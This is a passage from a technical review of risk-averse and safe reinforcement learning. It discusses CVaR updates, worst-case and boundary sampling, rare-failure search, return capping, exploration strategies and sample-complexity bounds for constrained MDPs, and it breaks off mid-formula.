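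It is less obvious why adding the sampler corrects this. With exact weights, the expected update at α′ = 1 favours the short path however often the guard appears. The sampler can still help by making the estimate of the guard's cost more precise, so that the agent switches paths sooner once α′ has fallen far enough. Clipping may also contribute. If the update weights the guard as though it were present in 29% of episodes, the agent in the example switches at α′ ≈ 0.76, after about 50 updates. An experiment with the sampler and schedule but without clipping would help to distinguish these explanations.

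The ablation is nonetheless the clearest evidence that changing the sampling can be necessary but not sufficient. It changes one component at a time, although the four agents did not learn from identical episodes because each policy collected its own. The maze is also small, and Greenberg and colleagues designed it to make the two difficulties visible.

### Starting at the edge of safety

CeSoR uses the agent's returns to learn which conditions are hard. An engineer who knows some of the physics can instead calculate them before training begins. Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025) do this in *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by starting every episode on the boundary of a region that the machine should never leave.

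Cao and colleagues assume that a linear model approximately describes the machine. From this model they compute a simple controller and a matrix P, which defines a safety envelope, the set of all states s with sᵀPs ≤ 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, s contains the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The quantity sᵀPs is zero at the balance point and grows as the system moves away from it. The envelope lies inside the hard limits on position and angle, and a policy counts as safe if every episode that starts in the envelope stays there. They define a worst-case condition as a state with sᵀPs = 1, where a small disturbance can push the system out.

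The envelope is an ellipsoid, so its boundary points are easy to compute:

1. Find the eigenvalues λᵢ of P and the matrix Q of its eigenvectors. In the rotated coordinates y = Qᵀs, the boundary is Σ λᵢyᵢ² = 1.
2. Rescale each coordinate by √λᵢ, which turns the ellipsoid into a unit sphere.
3. Choose n − 1 angles, where n is the number of state variables, to pick a point on the sphere.
4. Undo the scaling and the rotation to obtain a starting state.

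In two dimensions, an angle θ₁ gives y₁ = sin θ₁/√λ₁ and y₂ = cos θ₁/√λ₂. With eigenvalues 4 and 1 and an angle of 45 degrees, the point is (0.354, 0.707), which satisfies λ₁y₁² + λ₂y₂² = 4 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.

The training schedule goes through a grid of angles p times. If angle i takes qᵢ values, the number of episodes is

q₁ · p · (q₂ − 1) · … · (qₙ₋₁ − 1) + q₁ · p.

The pole has four state variables (n = 4). With five values per angle and two passes, this gives 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 + 10 = 170 episodes. Cao and colleagues discuss the formula under the heading "Episode Complexity", but it only counts the episodes in the schedule and doesn't prove that they are enough to learn a safe policy. The number of episodes also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The same grid would take 2,570 episodes with six variables and more than 10 million with twelve.

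Cao and colleagues compared boundary starts with random starts for the pole, using the same learning algorithm for both. They counted a training episode as failed if the system violated its safety limits. In one version the episode ended at a violation, and in the other it continued.

| Training episodes | Failed, boundary starts (ends at violation) | Failed, random starts (ends at violation) | Failed, boundary starts (continues) | Failed, random starts (continues) |
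|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 29 | 9 | 15 |
| 80 | 3 | 74 | 0 | 46 |
| 170 | 1 | 154 | 0 | 85 |

In tests with random friction, the policies trained from boundary starts also kept the pole safe from a much larger set of starting states. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap, because it remains when episodes continue after a violation. When episodes end at a violation, they can be very short, so the random-start agent probably received far fewer transitions from its 170 episodes in that version.

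"Worst-case" training produced surprisingly few failures because, as Cao and colleagues explain, boundary sampling avoids many states from which no controller could recover. For the random starts, they drew each variable independently from an interval with the same bounds as the envelope, so the starts filled a four-dimensional box. The envelope is an ellipsoid, which occupies at most π²/32, or 31%, of that box. On average, at least 69% of the random starts therefore lay outside the envelope, and many were harder than the "worst" cases. The experiment mainly shows the benefit of excluding unrecoverable starts. Comparing boundary starts with uniform starts inside the envelope would better test whether the edge is the best place to train.

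The method uses no importance weights, so it does not optimise performance under ordinary starting conditions. This suits its goal of keeping the system inside the envelope from any start, however unusual. A trajectory that leaves the envelope has to cross its boundary, so a policy that controls the system well there handles the most dangerous states.

Cao and colleagues trained each agent on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables for 400 episodes of up to 500 steps. Boundary starts again gave many more safe starting states than random starts, which caused large variation in training rewards over five repetitions. An agent trained from boundary starts without the model-based controller had no safe starting states after 400 episodes. As in the maze, harder conditions did not help a learner that could not yet succeed in them.

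The test with a four-legged robot provides less evidence about sampling. The agent trained for 1 million steps on only one hard condition, walking forward at 1 metre per second on slippery snow. It also walked well backward and on a wet road, and Cao and colleagues transferred the policy to a real robot. They compared it with a conventional controller and with a purely data-driven agent that trained for 10 million steps without making progress. Neither comparison used uniform sampling, so the tenfold difference in steps could come entirely from the physics model.

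Starting a real machine at the edge of its safe region is dangerous. Cao and colleagues recommend a simpler, verified backup controller that takes over whenever the system leaves that region.

### Searching for rare failures

When failures are extremely rare, even a sampler like CeSoR's may never collect enough of them to adjust itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this problem when testing trained agents. After 300,000 training episodes, their simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes would contain only about three falls, too few to learn which starting positions are dangerous.

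Early in training, the agent is weaker and the humanoid falls often, and the training records contain the starting condition of each fall. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability f(x) of failure from a starting condition x, given how far training had progressed. To find a failure of the final agent, they draw a set of starting conditions at random, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until the agent fails.

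| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing (median of 5 agents) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor (median of 5 agents) | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction factor | 198 | 3,100 |

On the humanoid, repeating the starting positions that had caused falls during training also found failures faster than random testing, but it took a median of about 10,000 episodes. The predictor therefore does more than memorise old failures.

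Uesato and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an old agent's failures can help to test a new one. In the model, the failure probability is g(x)·h, where g describes the difficulty of the condition x and h the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails r times as often as the final one, its data contain r times as many failures, so the network learns g about r times as fast. An error in h does no harm because it changes all predictions by the same factor. The method does not work if the hard cases move between the two stages of training, so that the final agent fails in completely different situations from its predecessors.

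Finding one failure and estimating the failure rate require different samplers. The fastest way to find a failure is to test the most dangerous condition repeatedly, but this gives no information about the others. An importance-weighted estimate of the failure rate has the lowest variance when the sampler draws each condition x in proportion to its ordinary probability times √f(x), where f(x) is the probability that the agent fails in that condition. If one condition fails once in 100 runs and another, equally common, fails once in 10,000, the sampler should choose the first ten times as often. Sampling in proportion to f would choose it 100 times as often, and a rare failure in the second condition would then have a very large weight. The weighted estimate remains unbiased even if the predictor of f is inaccurate, as long as it never assigns zero risk to a condition in which the agent can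 fail.

These reductions apply to evaluation. Uesato and colleagues mention that the discovered failures could be used for training, but finding a failure 3,100 times faster does not mean that an agent would learn to avoid it that much faster. Training still requires finding a better action, and training on failures without weighting them would shift the objective towards them. The low episode counts also depend on the tester already having training records, which include the falls that occurred during training.

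Shuo Feng and colleagues used a related method, dense reinforcement learning, to train simulated background vehicles to create dangerous situations for an automated car under test. According to Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, the team removed long stretches in which everyone drove as expected and kept the moments that demand a reaction, such as a driver running a red light. In tests on physical tracks with a real automated car and simulated traffic, the team reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

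*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a similar method. It starts training in critical states, removes the uncritical states from each recorded sequence and joins the rest together. If only 5 of 500 steps are critical, the signal from a crash passes back through 5 steps instead of 500. The method needs fewer episodes to produce a crash and fewer transitions in the update. But it depends on identifying critical states correctly, because the learner cannot learn that a discarded state was important.

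### Adversaries and uncontrollable conditions

*TCRL* (2026) trains constrained agents against an adversary that disturbs their observations. The disturbances are linked from one step to the next, as they would be with a persistent sensor fault. The method estimates the worst-case cost in each state and uses this estimate in the safety constraint. This protects against a chosen class of disturbances, however rare they are in practice, so the method is closer to Cao and colleagues' boundary training than to CeSoR, which weights its samples to reflect how often conditions ordinarily occur.

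A designer can also give the agent more information about danger in every episode. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning and the search for dangerous scenarios as ways to expose failures. It proposes a risk field, which gives a driving agent a continuous measure of danger from the surrounding traffic, so the agent can learn that a situation is risky without crashing.

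Sampling harder conditions requires control over the environment's randomness. A warehouse manager can wet a floor or schedule more traffic, but a trading agent cannot produce a market crash on demand, and a designer working only with recorded data can't create new episodes at all. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* mentions this requirement when discussing earlier methods. Without such control, the remaining option is to get more from ordinary episodes, as *Return Capping* (2025) does with an update that uses all of them.

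## Changing the risk-averse update instead of the sampling

An agent limited to ordinary episodes can't make bad ones more common, but it can learn more from the good ones that the standard CVaR update discards. Several newer methods do this by starting from a formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − R, 0)] }.

The expression is largest when y is the α-quantile of the return. If the designer fixes y in advance, maximising the expression over policies is the same as maximising E[min(R, y)], the average return with each return capped at y. This is an ordinary average, so every episode counts towards it.

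### Capping the return

Mead and colleagues' *Return Capping* fixes y at the α-quantile of the return under the best CVaR policy. As *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* describes the method, the agent receives

min(kₜ, y) − min(kₜ₋₁, y)

at step t, where kₜ is the total reward so far. Apart from a constant, these payments add up to min(R, y).

Capping returns fixes the zero gradient as well as the waste of data. In the earlier example, the robot's CVaR stays the same when its collision rate falls from 30% to 10%. If a collision gives a return of −1 and any other episode gives 0, the best policy's 5% quantile, which sets the cap, is 0 because that policy rarely collides. The robot's average capped return then rises from −0.3 to −0.1, and the agent can learn from the improvement.

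A variant of the maze shows how the cap also makes the agent avoid risk. Each step costs 1 point, the goal is worth 10, and an episode ends after 100 steps. The short path crosses a red square with a random reward whose standard deviation is 30. If the long path always returns 0 and the short path returns 2 on average, an agent that maximises average return takes the short path. With a cap of 0, the short path's high returns no longer offset its low ones, and its average falls to about −11, below the long path's 0. Running out of time still returns −100, so the agent can learn both to reach the goal and to prefer the safer path.

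Nobody knows the best policy's quantile before training, so the cap is hard to set. If it is too high, the objective approaches the ordinary average. If it is too low, all policies that clear it score the same. In the maze, the experimenters could calculate the cap. For two harder problems, they chose it from four candidates between 230 and 290, and the learning curves leave out the episodes used to test the rejected candidates. The payments also add up exactly only without discounting.

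### Learning for every cap at once

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, avoid choosing a cap in advance. They build on a method by Bäuerle and Ott that adds a number z, the budget, to the agent's state. A starting budget of z corresponds to a cap of y = −z. After a reward r, the budget becomes (r + z)/γ, and a negative budget means that the agent has fallen short of the cap. Bäuerle and Ott's agent receives nothing until the end of the episode, when it pays for the final shortfall. Muni and colleagues pay it at every step:

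r̃ = max(−z, 0) − max(−(r + z), 0).

This is the shortfall before the step minus the shortfall after it. The table shows an example without discounting, in which a robot starts with a budget of 20 and loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater.

| Step | Reward | Budget afterwards | Payment, Bäuerle and Ott | Payment, Muni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
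| 3 | −10 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 (end) | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Both schemes give a total reward of −2, but the second penalizes the robot at the step where the damage occurs. Without discounting, these rewards are the same as in return capping with y = −z. With discounting, dividing by γ keeps the total correct.

The main gain in data use comes from relabelling. The next budget can be calculated from the current budget and the reward, so one real transition can update the value estimates for every possible budget. Muni and colleagues used a grid of 5,000 budgets, which gives 5,000 updates per transition. A single training run then yields a policy for every risk level. The extra updates require computation and add no new information about how often a move goes wrong.

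They tested the method on a small grid of terrain with craters, where the robot sometimes slips in an unintended direction. After 50,000 training iterations (each one a transition in their pseudocode), the learned values had converged to those of an exact calculation. At small α, the learned policies had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy (one that maximises average return). The experiment shows that the method finds the right policies in a small problem, but it doesn't measure whether the method needs fewer episodes than the standard CVaR update.

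The method stores its values in a table, so it rounds the budget to a grid, which introduces an error. If neighbouring budgets are Δ apart, the error in the optimal CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). With γ = 0.95 and a largest penalty of 10, the worst possible return is −200, and a grid of 5,000 budgets has a spacing of 0.08. The bound is then about 1.5/α, or 30 points at α = 0.05. The actual error may be much smaller, since Muni and colleagues found that their upper and lower estimates converged as they refined the grid.

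Training is also less cautious than the final policy. As written, the algorithm draws each episode's starting budget uniformly from a range centred on zero, so about half the episodes start with a negative budget. When rewards are never positive, every loss in those episodes counts in full, and the agent behaves like a risk-neutral learner even if the user wants only a cautious policy.

### Adding a quantile objective

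A CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below level α. The method in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, called CVaR-VaR ("value at risk" is another name for a quantile), uses this fact to maximise

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(R) + ω · (average β-quantile of R, for β between 0 and α).

The two terms are equal, so the weight ω between 0 and 1 leaves the objective unchanged. They lead to different gradient estimates, however, because the quantile term can use every episode. One update goes as follows:

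1. Run N episodes, and draw a starting level α₀ between 0 and α for each.
2. In each state s, look up v(s, αₜ), the estimated αₜ-quantile of the remaining return.
3. After a reward r, calculate how much the rest of the episode must return to meet this estimate, which is (v − r)/γ. The next level is the lowest one whose estimated quantile in the new state is at least that amount.
4. Score the action. In the simplest version, the score is αₜ minus the probability that the return from s falls short of v(s, αₜ).
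5. Average the policy gradient over all steps of all N episodes, weighted by these scores. Add ω times this gradient to (1 − ω) times the standard CVaR gradient, and update the policy.
6. Update v at all levels by quantile regression.

At a level of 5%, an action with a 2% chance of falling short has a score of 0.03, and one with a 30% chance has a score of −0.25. Step 3 adjusts the level based on what has already happened. After a heavy loss, the agent needs a good outcome to get back to the estimate, so the level rises. After a good start, even a poor outcome is enough to reach the estimate, so the level falls.

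The added gradient fixes both failures. Every episode contributes to it, and it can be non-zero even when the worst returns all tie, because v still distinguishes states near the goal from states where the agent is lost. But the quality of the gradient depends on the estimates in v, and it is not known whether the quantile update converges from an arbitrary start. In two of the three test problems, the experimenters therefore reduced ω from 0.5 to zero during training. Once ω reaches zero, the agent uses the standard update again and discards most of its data.

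The estimates are also coarse, covering only ten levels (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%). If the algorithm rounds α₀ to the nearest level, it always starts at 5% when α = 0.1, so the second term becomes a single quantile. That quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so only the CVaR term accounts for their severity.

The policy depends only on the current state, although the best CVaR policy can also depend on the rewards so far. Muni and colleagues' policy can account for those rewards because it observes the budget.

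### Five updates on the same problems

The same paper provides the fairest available comparison of these updates. Every method collected 20 episodes per update, and each learning curve is an average of ten runs. The maze is the variant with the red square. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft gets a large random reward with mean zero if it lands on the right half of the ground, so a cautious agent lands on the left. In InvertedPendulum, a cart must balance a pole while avoiding a region where each step's reward is noisy. Predictive CVaR, a method by Kim and Min, multiplies each reward by the estimated probability that the episode will end in the tail.

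| Update | Maze, α = 0.1 | LunarLander, α = 0.2 | InvertedPendulum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR | Failed | Slow to reach high returns | Slow, but cautious |
| Predictive CVaR | Some early reward, then failed | Failed | High return, not reliably cautious |
| Return capping | High return, long path in some runs only | High return, fewer left landings than CVaR-VaR | High return, not reliably cautious |
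| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than standard | Faster than standard, slower than the rest |
| CVaR-VaR | Quickly learned the long path | High return, nearly always landed left | High return and cautious |

CVaR-VaR was the only method that combined high returns with reliable caution on all three problems. CeSoR was not a baseline because it needs control over the environment's randomness, so the comparison does not show whether a better update can replace harder training conditions.

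The test conditions put the baselines at a disadvantage. With batches of 20 episodes and α = 0.1, each standard update uses a single episode, whereas Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400. To keep the comparison equal, the experimenters also removed return capping's reuse of older episodes, and they acknowledge that their results may differ from those of Mead and colleagues. They report learning curves but not how many episodes each method needs to reach a given CVaR, so the results support a ranking at this batch size but not a general estimate of how many episodes a method saves.

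### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues leave the CVaR objective alone and change the form of the policy. A driver on an empty road can behave like any other driver and needs extra caution only near other cars. They therefore write the policy as

π(a|s) = w(s) · π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) · πⁿ(a|s),

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and the weight w(s) between 0 and 1 decides how often the agent uses π′ in state s. In their maze, which has the same red square, the trained agent gave π′ a high weight only near the start, where the two paths divide. After that it could follow the risk-neutral policy to the goal.

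The two parts learn from different data. The standard CVaR gradient trains π′ and w on the tail of the current batch, while an offline method called implicit Q-learning trains πⁿ on a store of all episodes. The mixture therefore uses good episodes, but it does not make the CVaR gradient more precise. On LunarLander, with 30 episodes per update and α = 0.1, that gradient still came from only two episodes.

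It fixes the zero gradient indirectly. Because πⁿ steers towards the goal, fewer episodes time out, and the worst episodes become those with heavy losses on the red square. The agent needs these episodes to learn to avoid the square.

Luo and colleagues used batches of 15 to 50 episodes, depending on the problem:

- In the maze (50 episodes, α = 0.1), the mixture learned the long path, while the standard update's gradient was zero most of the time. But the experimenters calculated πⁿ beforehand and gave it to the agent, so the learning curve leaves out the cost of learning it.
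- On LunarLander, the mixture matched the average return of a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often.
- On InvertedPendulum (30 episodes, α = 0.2), the standard update also learned a cautious policy.
- On HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated walking robots (15 episodes, α = 0.2), agents with the standard update stayed near their starting point. With the mixture they walked away from the noisy region.

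The batch sizes, and in some cases the risk level or the hazard's position, differ from those in the table above, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. The later experiments weaken two of these findings. The mixture was only slightly better than the standard update on LunarLander, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* leaves out the walking robots because an agent can earn high returns in those tasks while wandering near the origin, which makes caution hard to identify.

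The mixture can represent any policy, since w(s) can be 1 everywhere. But if the task needs caution in most states, π′ has to learn nearly everything from the tail, and the advantage disappears. Training the risk-neutral part first doesn't work well either. When Luo and colleagues trained a risk-neutral policy for the first 3,000 LunarLander episodes and then froze it, the mixture ended up less cautious. They suggest the frozen policy had seen too few states along the cautious route to act well there.

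### Combining a better update with harder sampling

Luo and colleagues also directly compared a changed update with changed sampling in one experiment, using Greenberg and colleagues' car-following problem. Every method used α = 0.05 and 80 episodes per update.

| Method | Changes the sampling? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR update | No | Worst average and worst CVaR |
| Mixture | No | Better than standard |
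| Mixture with CeSoR's risk schedule | No | Faster than the mixture early on, same final average |
| CeSoR | Yes | Fastest, with the best CVaR |
| Mixture with all of CeSoR | Yes | About as good as CeSoR |

If the designer can control the leading car, adding the mixture to CeSoR brings no measurable improvement. Without that control, the mixture still improves on the standard update and comes fairly close to CeSoR. The comparison covers only one simulated problem, but the task, risk level and batch size all match.

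The case for changing the sampling is stronger than this small gap suggests. In the maze, LunarLander and InvertedPendulum, the hazard appears every time the agent enters the risky region, so even a small batch from an untrained agent contains many examples. When failures are rare, most small batches contain none, and the agent cannot learn about a failure that is missing from both the batch and the stored data, whichever update it uses.

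Combining the two approaches requires importance weights wherever the method learns from the altered episodes:

- For return capping, each episode's contribution needs its weight. Since this update also uses ordinary episodes, whose weights exceed 1 when hard conditions are more common, it gains less from a large shift than an update that uses only the tail.
- For CVaR-VaR, the weights must also enter the quantile estimates, or v will describe an environment that is too dangerous.
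- For the mixture, the stored episodes need weights too, or πⁿ will be more cautious than a risk-neutral policy should be.
- For Muni and colleagues' method, harder starting states need no weights, because it learns a separate value for each state. Hidden conditions, such as a guard the agent cannot see, do need them.

### Spending a fixed budget of updates

*Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) changes both the learning rates and the choice of samples. Unlike the other methods, it applies CVaR to the outcome of each step and passes the result back to the previous step, rather than applying CVaR to the totals of whole episodes. This can be much more pessimistic. For ten independent losses, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean of the worst 20% of totals is 4.4, while applying the same criterion at every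 step gives 14.

The algorithm's inner loop estimates the threshold y where the tail of losses begins, and its outer loop uses y to update the value of each action. This update can amplify errors in y. If the tail is the worst 20% of losses, a loss x above the threshold produces a target of 5x − 4y, so underestimating y by 1 makes the target too high by 4.

Wu and colleagues tested their changes on daily Bitcoin trading, with 27 market states and six possible positions. They added the changes one at a time and measured how far the learned values were from satisfying the equation that defines the correct ones. An error of zero would mean that the learned values satisfied the equation exactly on the training data.

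| Change added | What it alters | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | | 1.220 |
| Inner steps shrink with visits to each state and action | Learning rate | 3.530 |
| Inner steps also shrink as the outer loop slows | Learning rate | 0.612 |
| Early correction of y | Update | 0.608 |
| Least-updated actions first, then mostly the best | Sampling | 0.237 |
| Average over several inner estimates | Update | 0.225 |
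| Automatic choice of settings | Learning rate and number of inner samples | 0.185 |

The changes added before the sampling rule together halve the error, and the sampling rule then removes 61% of what is left. For the first 60% of the budget, this rule chooses the action with the fewest outer updates. After that, 90% of the time it chooses the action that looks best. The rule's effect might have been different if Wu and colleagues had added it first.

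Sampling here means reusing recorded data, and the budget of 856,000 samples consists of 400 passes over the same 2,140 price changes. Wu and colleagues assume that the agent's position does not affect the price, so they can calculate the loss of any position on any recorded day. The agent can therefore try a different action without collecting new data or causing new losses, whereas a robot would have to carry out the action to learn its result.

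A smaller error on the training data also does not necessarily make the policy much safer. On later price data, the average loss over the worst 40% of days fell from 0.50% with the fixed settings to 0.41% with all the changes, while keeping a constant 20% of the portfolio in Bitcoin gave 0.42%. The full method earned more than this constant position over the test period, 23.6% against 11.3%, but the test covers a single history of one asset.

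## Exploring where estimates are uncertain, and how many episodes it takes

Wu and colleagues could safely favour little-tried actions because they worked from recorded prices, but a robot can cause harm when it tries unfamiliar actions. Many exploration methods accept this risk and aim to find a good policy in as few episodes as possible. They suit simulators, or warehouses where a violation would scrape a shelf but not injure a worker.

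### A choice between two aisles

The simplest way to explore, known as epsilon-greedy, is to take a random action some of the time and otherwise the action that looks best. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers on time in 80% of episodes through aisle A and 50% through aisle B, but doesn't know these rates. If it chooses at random in 10% of episodes, half of those random choices send it through B, even after it is clear that A is better. Over 10,000 episodes, that adds up to about 500 trips through B.

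An optimistic robot acts as if each aisle were as good as the data allow. It calculates a confidence interval for each aisle's on-time rate and takes the aisle with the higher upper limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% interval after n trips extends about 1.36/√n on either side of the observed rate. The upper limit can be high because the aisle is good or because the robot has rarely tried it. In the second case, a few more trips lower the limit and the robot stops choosing that aisle. The table assumes that the observed rates equal the true ones.

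| Trips through A | Upper limit for A | Trips through B, optimistic | Upper limit for B | Trips through B, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 10 | 0.93 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 16 | 0.84 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 19 | 0.81 | 526 |

Optimism performs slightly worse at first and much better later. A guarantee that holds for all 10,000 episodes at once requires wider intervals, which raise the final number of trips through B from 19 to about 64. A designer could also reduce the share of random choices over time, but would have to guess how quickly to do so.

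Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, replaces the upper limit with a random draw. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible on-time rates, draws a pair of rates before each episode, and takes the aisle with the higher drawn rate. If it starts with all rates equally likely and then has 4 successes in 5 trips through A and 2 in 5 through B, it has a 12% chance of choosing B in the next episode. After 80 successes in 100 trips through A and 10 in 20 through B, that chance is less than 1%. In larger problems, the robot draws a set of transition probabilities and follows the best policy for them throughout the episode.

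### Adding a cost limit

Suppose the robot also scrapes a shelf in 16% of its trips through A but never in B, and the limit is 0.1 scrapes per episode. The best policy takes A in 62.5% of episodes, chosen at random, and B in the rest. Constrained problems often need such mixtures.

An optimistic robot uses the lower bound on the scrape rate, so it favours A as long as the true rate could still be within the 10% limit. It starts to mix in trips through B only when the lower bound, 0.16 − 1.36/√n, reaches 0.1, after about 512 trips. By then it has scraped shelves about 82 times, 31 more than the limit allows for that many episodes.

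If an action's cost rate exceeds the limit by g, the robot needs about 1.84/g² trips to discover this and causes about 1.84/g excess scrapes in the process. An action that exceeds the limit by 0.01 therefore causes about 184 excess scrapes, six times as many as one that exceeds it by 0.06. Slightly unsafe actions do more total damage during optimistic exploration than very unsafe ones because they take so much longer to detect.

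With posterior sampling, the robot also draws a scrape rate and finds the best policy that meets the limit in the drawn environment. In roughly half the draws, the scrape rate is lower than the true one, so the robot uses A too often. In a larger problem, the drawn environment may have no policy that meets the limit, so the robot needs a fallback rule.

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, point out that a constrained problem built from plain estimates of the transition probabilities may also have no solution, even if the true problem has one. They therefore let the planner choose any transition probabilities inside the confidence intervals. This optimism encourages exploration, and it also ensures that the planning problem has a solution as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities.

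### Bounds when a small miss is acceptable

The most precise results cover tabular problems, in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for each of S states and A actions. Each episode lasts H steps, and every step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. The agent must return a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with high probability. The policy's expected cost may exceed the limit d by up to ε under relaxed feasibility, but must not exceed d under strict feasibility.

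HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues gave an early bound for the relaxed case. Before each episode, their online algorithm updates the confidence intervals, and a linear program finds the policy and the plausible transition probabilities that together promise the highest return within the limit. The agent then follows this policy for one episode. In all but at most about

S²AH²/ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors, the policy in use is within ε of both targets. The bad episodes need not come first. The number of constraints enters only through a logarithm, so with a 5% chance of failure, going from one constraint to 100 roughly doubles the bound.

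HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also tested the online method on grids of 9 and 25 squares against a version that sampled every state and action equally often from a generative model. Even in these very small problems, the online method came closer to the best policy with fewer samples. They attribute this to its frequent visits to the states and actions that matter most.

The factor S² comes from a difficulty that constraints add to the proof. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy from the start is also the best from every later state, so proofs can focus on a single policy. This may not hold when the total cost is limited, so HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues had to prove that their estimates were accurate for all policies at once.

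Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, remove the extra factor by putting a price λ on cost. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from visit counts, and update them only when the number of visits to some state and action at a given step has doubled.
2. Add a bonus to each reward and subtract one from each cost. Both bonuses shrink as visits accumulate.
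3. Find the best policy for reward minus λ times cost, which is an ordinary planning problem. Raise λ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lower it otherwise. Repeat this step many times.
4. Mix the resulting policies and run the mixture for one episode.

The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all K episodes. Liu and colleagues show that the total return lost over those episodes, called regret, grows no faster than √(SAH³K) apart from logarithmic factors and a small planning error. The average loss per episode is therefore about √(SAH³/K), and it falls to ε when

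K ≈ SAH³/ε².

The same calculation applies to the cost. This rate is also the lowest possible for problems without a constraint, so in the worst case, adding a constraint that the agent may violate by up to ε barely increases the number of episodes.

The powers of H in the two bounds are not directly comparable, because HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues assume the same transition probabilities at every step, while Liu and colleagues let them vary. A rough conversion, which treats each state at each step as a separate state, turns the earlier bound into S²AH³/ε², so the improvement is a factor of S.

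### What the safety margin costs

To satisfy the limit d exactly, Liu and colleagues plan with a tighter limit, d − Δ, so that estimation errors up to Δ do not cause a violation. The safety margin ζ, the distance between d and the expected cost of the safest policy, determines how large Δ can be.

Take the best policy that meets the limit d, and replace it with the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. This lowers the expected cost by enough to meet the tighter limit. Returns lie between 0 and H, so the replacement loses at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss to ε/2, the designer must set

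Δ = ζε/(2H).

The agent must now estimate costs to within about Δ, whereas the relaxed problem required only ε. Substituting Δ for ε in SAH³/ε² gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), and dropping the constant 4 gives the bound that Liu and colleagues prove. Because ζ is squared in the denominator, halving it quadruples the number of episodes.

The relaxed bound does not contain ζ because the algorithm can loosen the limit to d + ε/2 while planning. This creates a margin of at least ε/2 even if the original problem has none.

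The table evaluates the formulas for 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, which is 5% of the largest possible return. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between the values are informative.

| Requirement | Episodes | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, any margin | 3.2 million | 64 million |
| Strict, ζ = 2 | 320 million | 6.4 billion |
| Strict, ζ = 1 | 1.28 billion | 25.6 billion |
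| Strict, ζ = 0.5 | 5.12 billion | 102.4 billion |

Costs cannot be negative, so ζ cannot exceed the limit d. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 episodes and each failure has a cost of 1, ζ is at most 0.001, and with 20 steps the strict formula gives a value at least 400 million times that of the relaxed one. These strict guarantees therefore require the most data when limits are tight, as they need to be when failures cause serious harm.

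Liu and colleagues argue that the strict rate is also the best possible. They start from a lower bound by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) for learning with a generative model in a setting that has a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon. An online learner can't beat this bound, because a learner with a generative model could simulate the same episodes. However, the bound counts transitions, and each episode contains H of them, so a lower bound of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) transitions implies only SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes. The missing factor of H could come from transition probabilities that differ at every step, since these multiply the number of unknowns by H, but Liu and colleagues do not state this. The dependence on ε and ζ is the same either way.

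In these results, the total violation during training is found by subtracting the limit d from each episode's expected cost and adding up the differences, with a negative total counted as zero. Episodes under the limit therefore offset those over it. If the limit is 0.1, a policy with cost 0.2 and one with cost 0 cancel out. The strict guarantee likewise applies to the final mixture of policies, so some policies in it may exceed the limit. According to Liu and colleagues, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta proposed a stricter measure in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), which counts only the amounts above the limit.

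### Limits on the probability of a high cost

A limit on expected cost does not control how often an episode has a very high cost. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study chance constraints, which require the total discounted cost to stay below d with probability at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm tracks the remaining cost budget, much as Muni and colleagues' method does, and works backward from the end of the episode to calculate the probability of exceeding the budget. At every step it assumes the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. It accepts a policy only if the calculated probability is safely below δ.

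Lu and Yi prove that the algorithm needs about

SA · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

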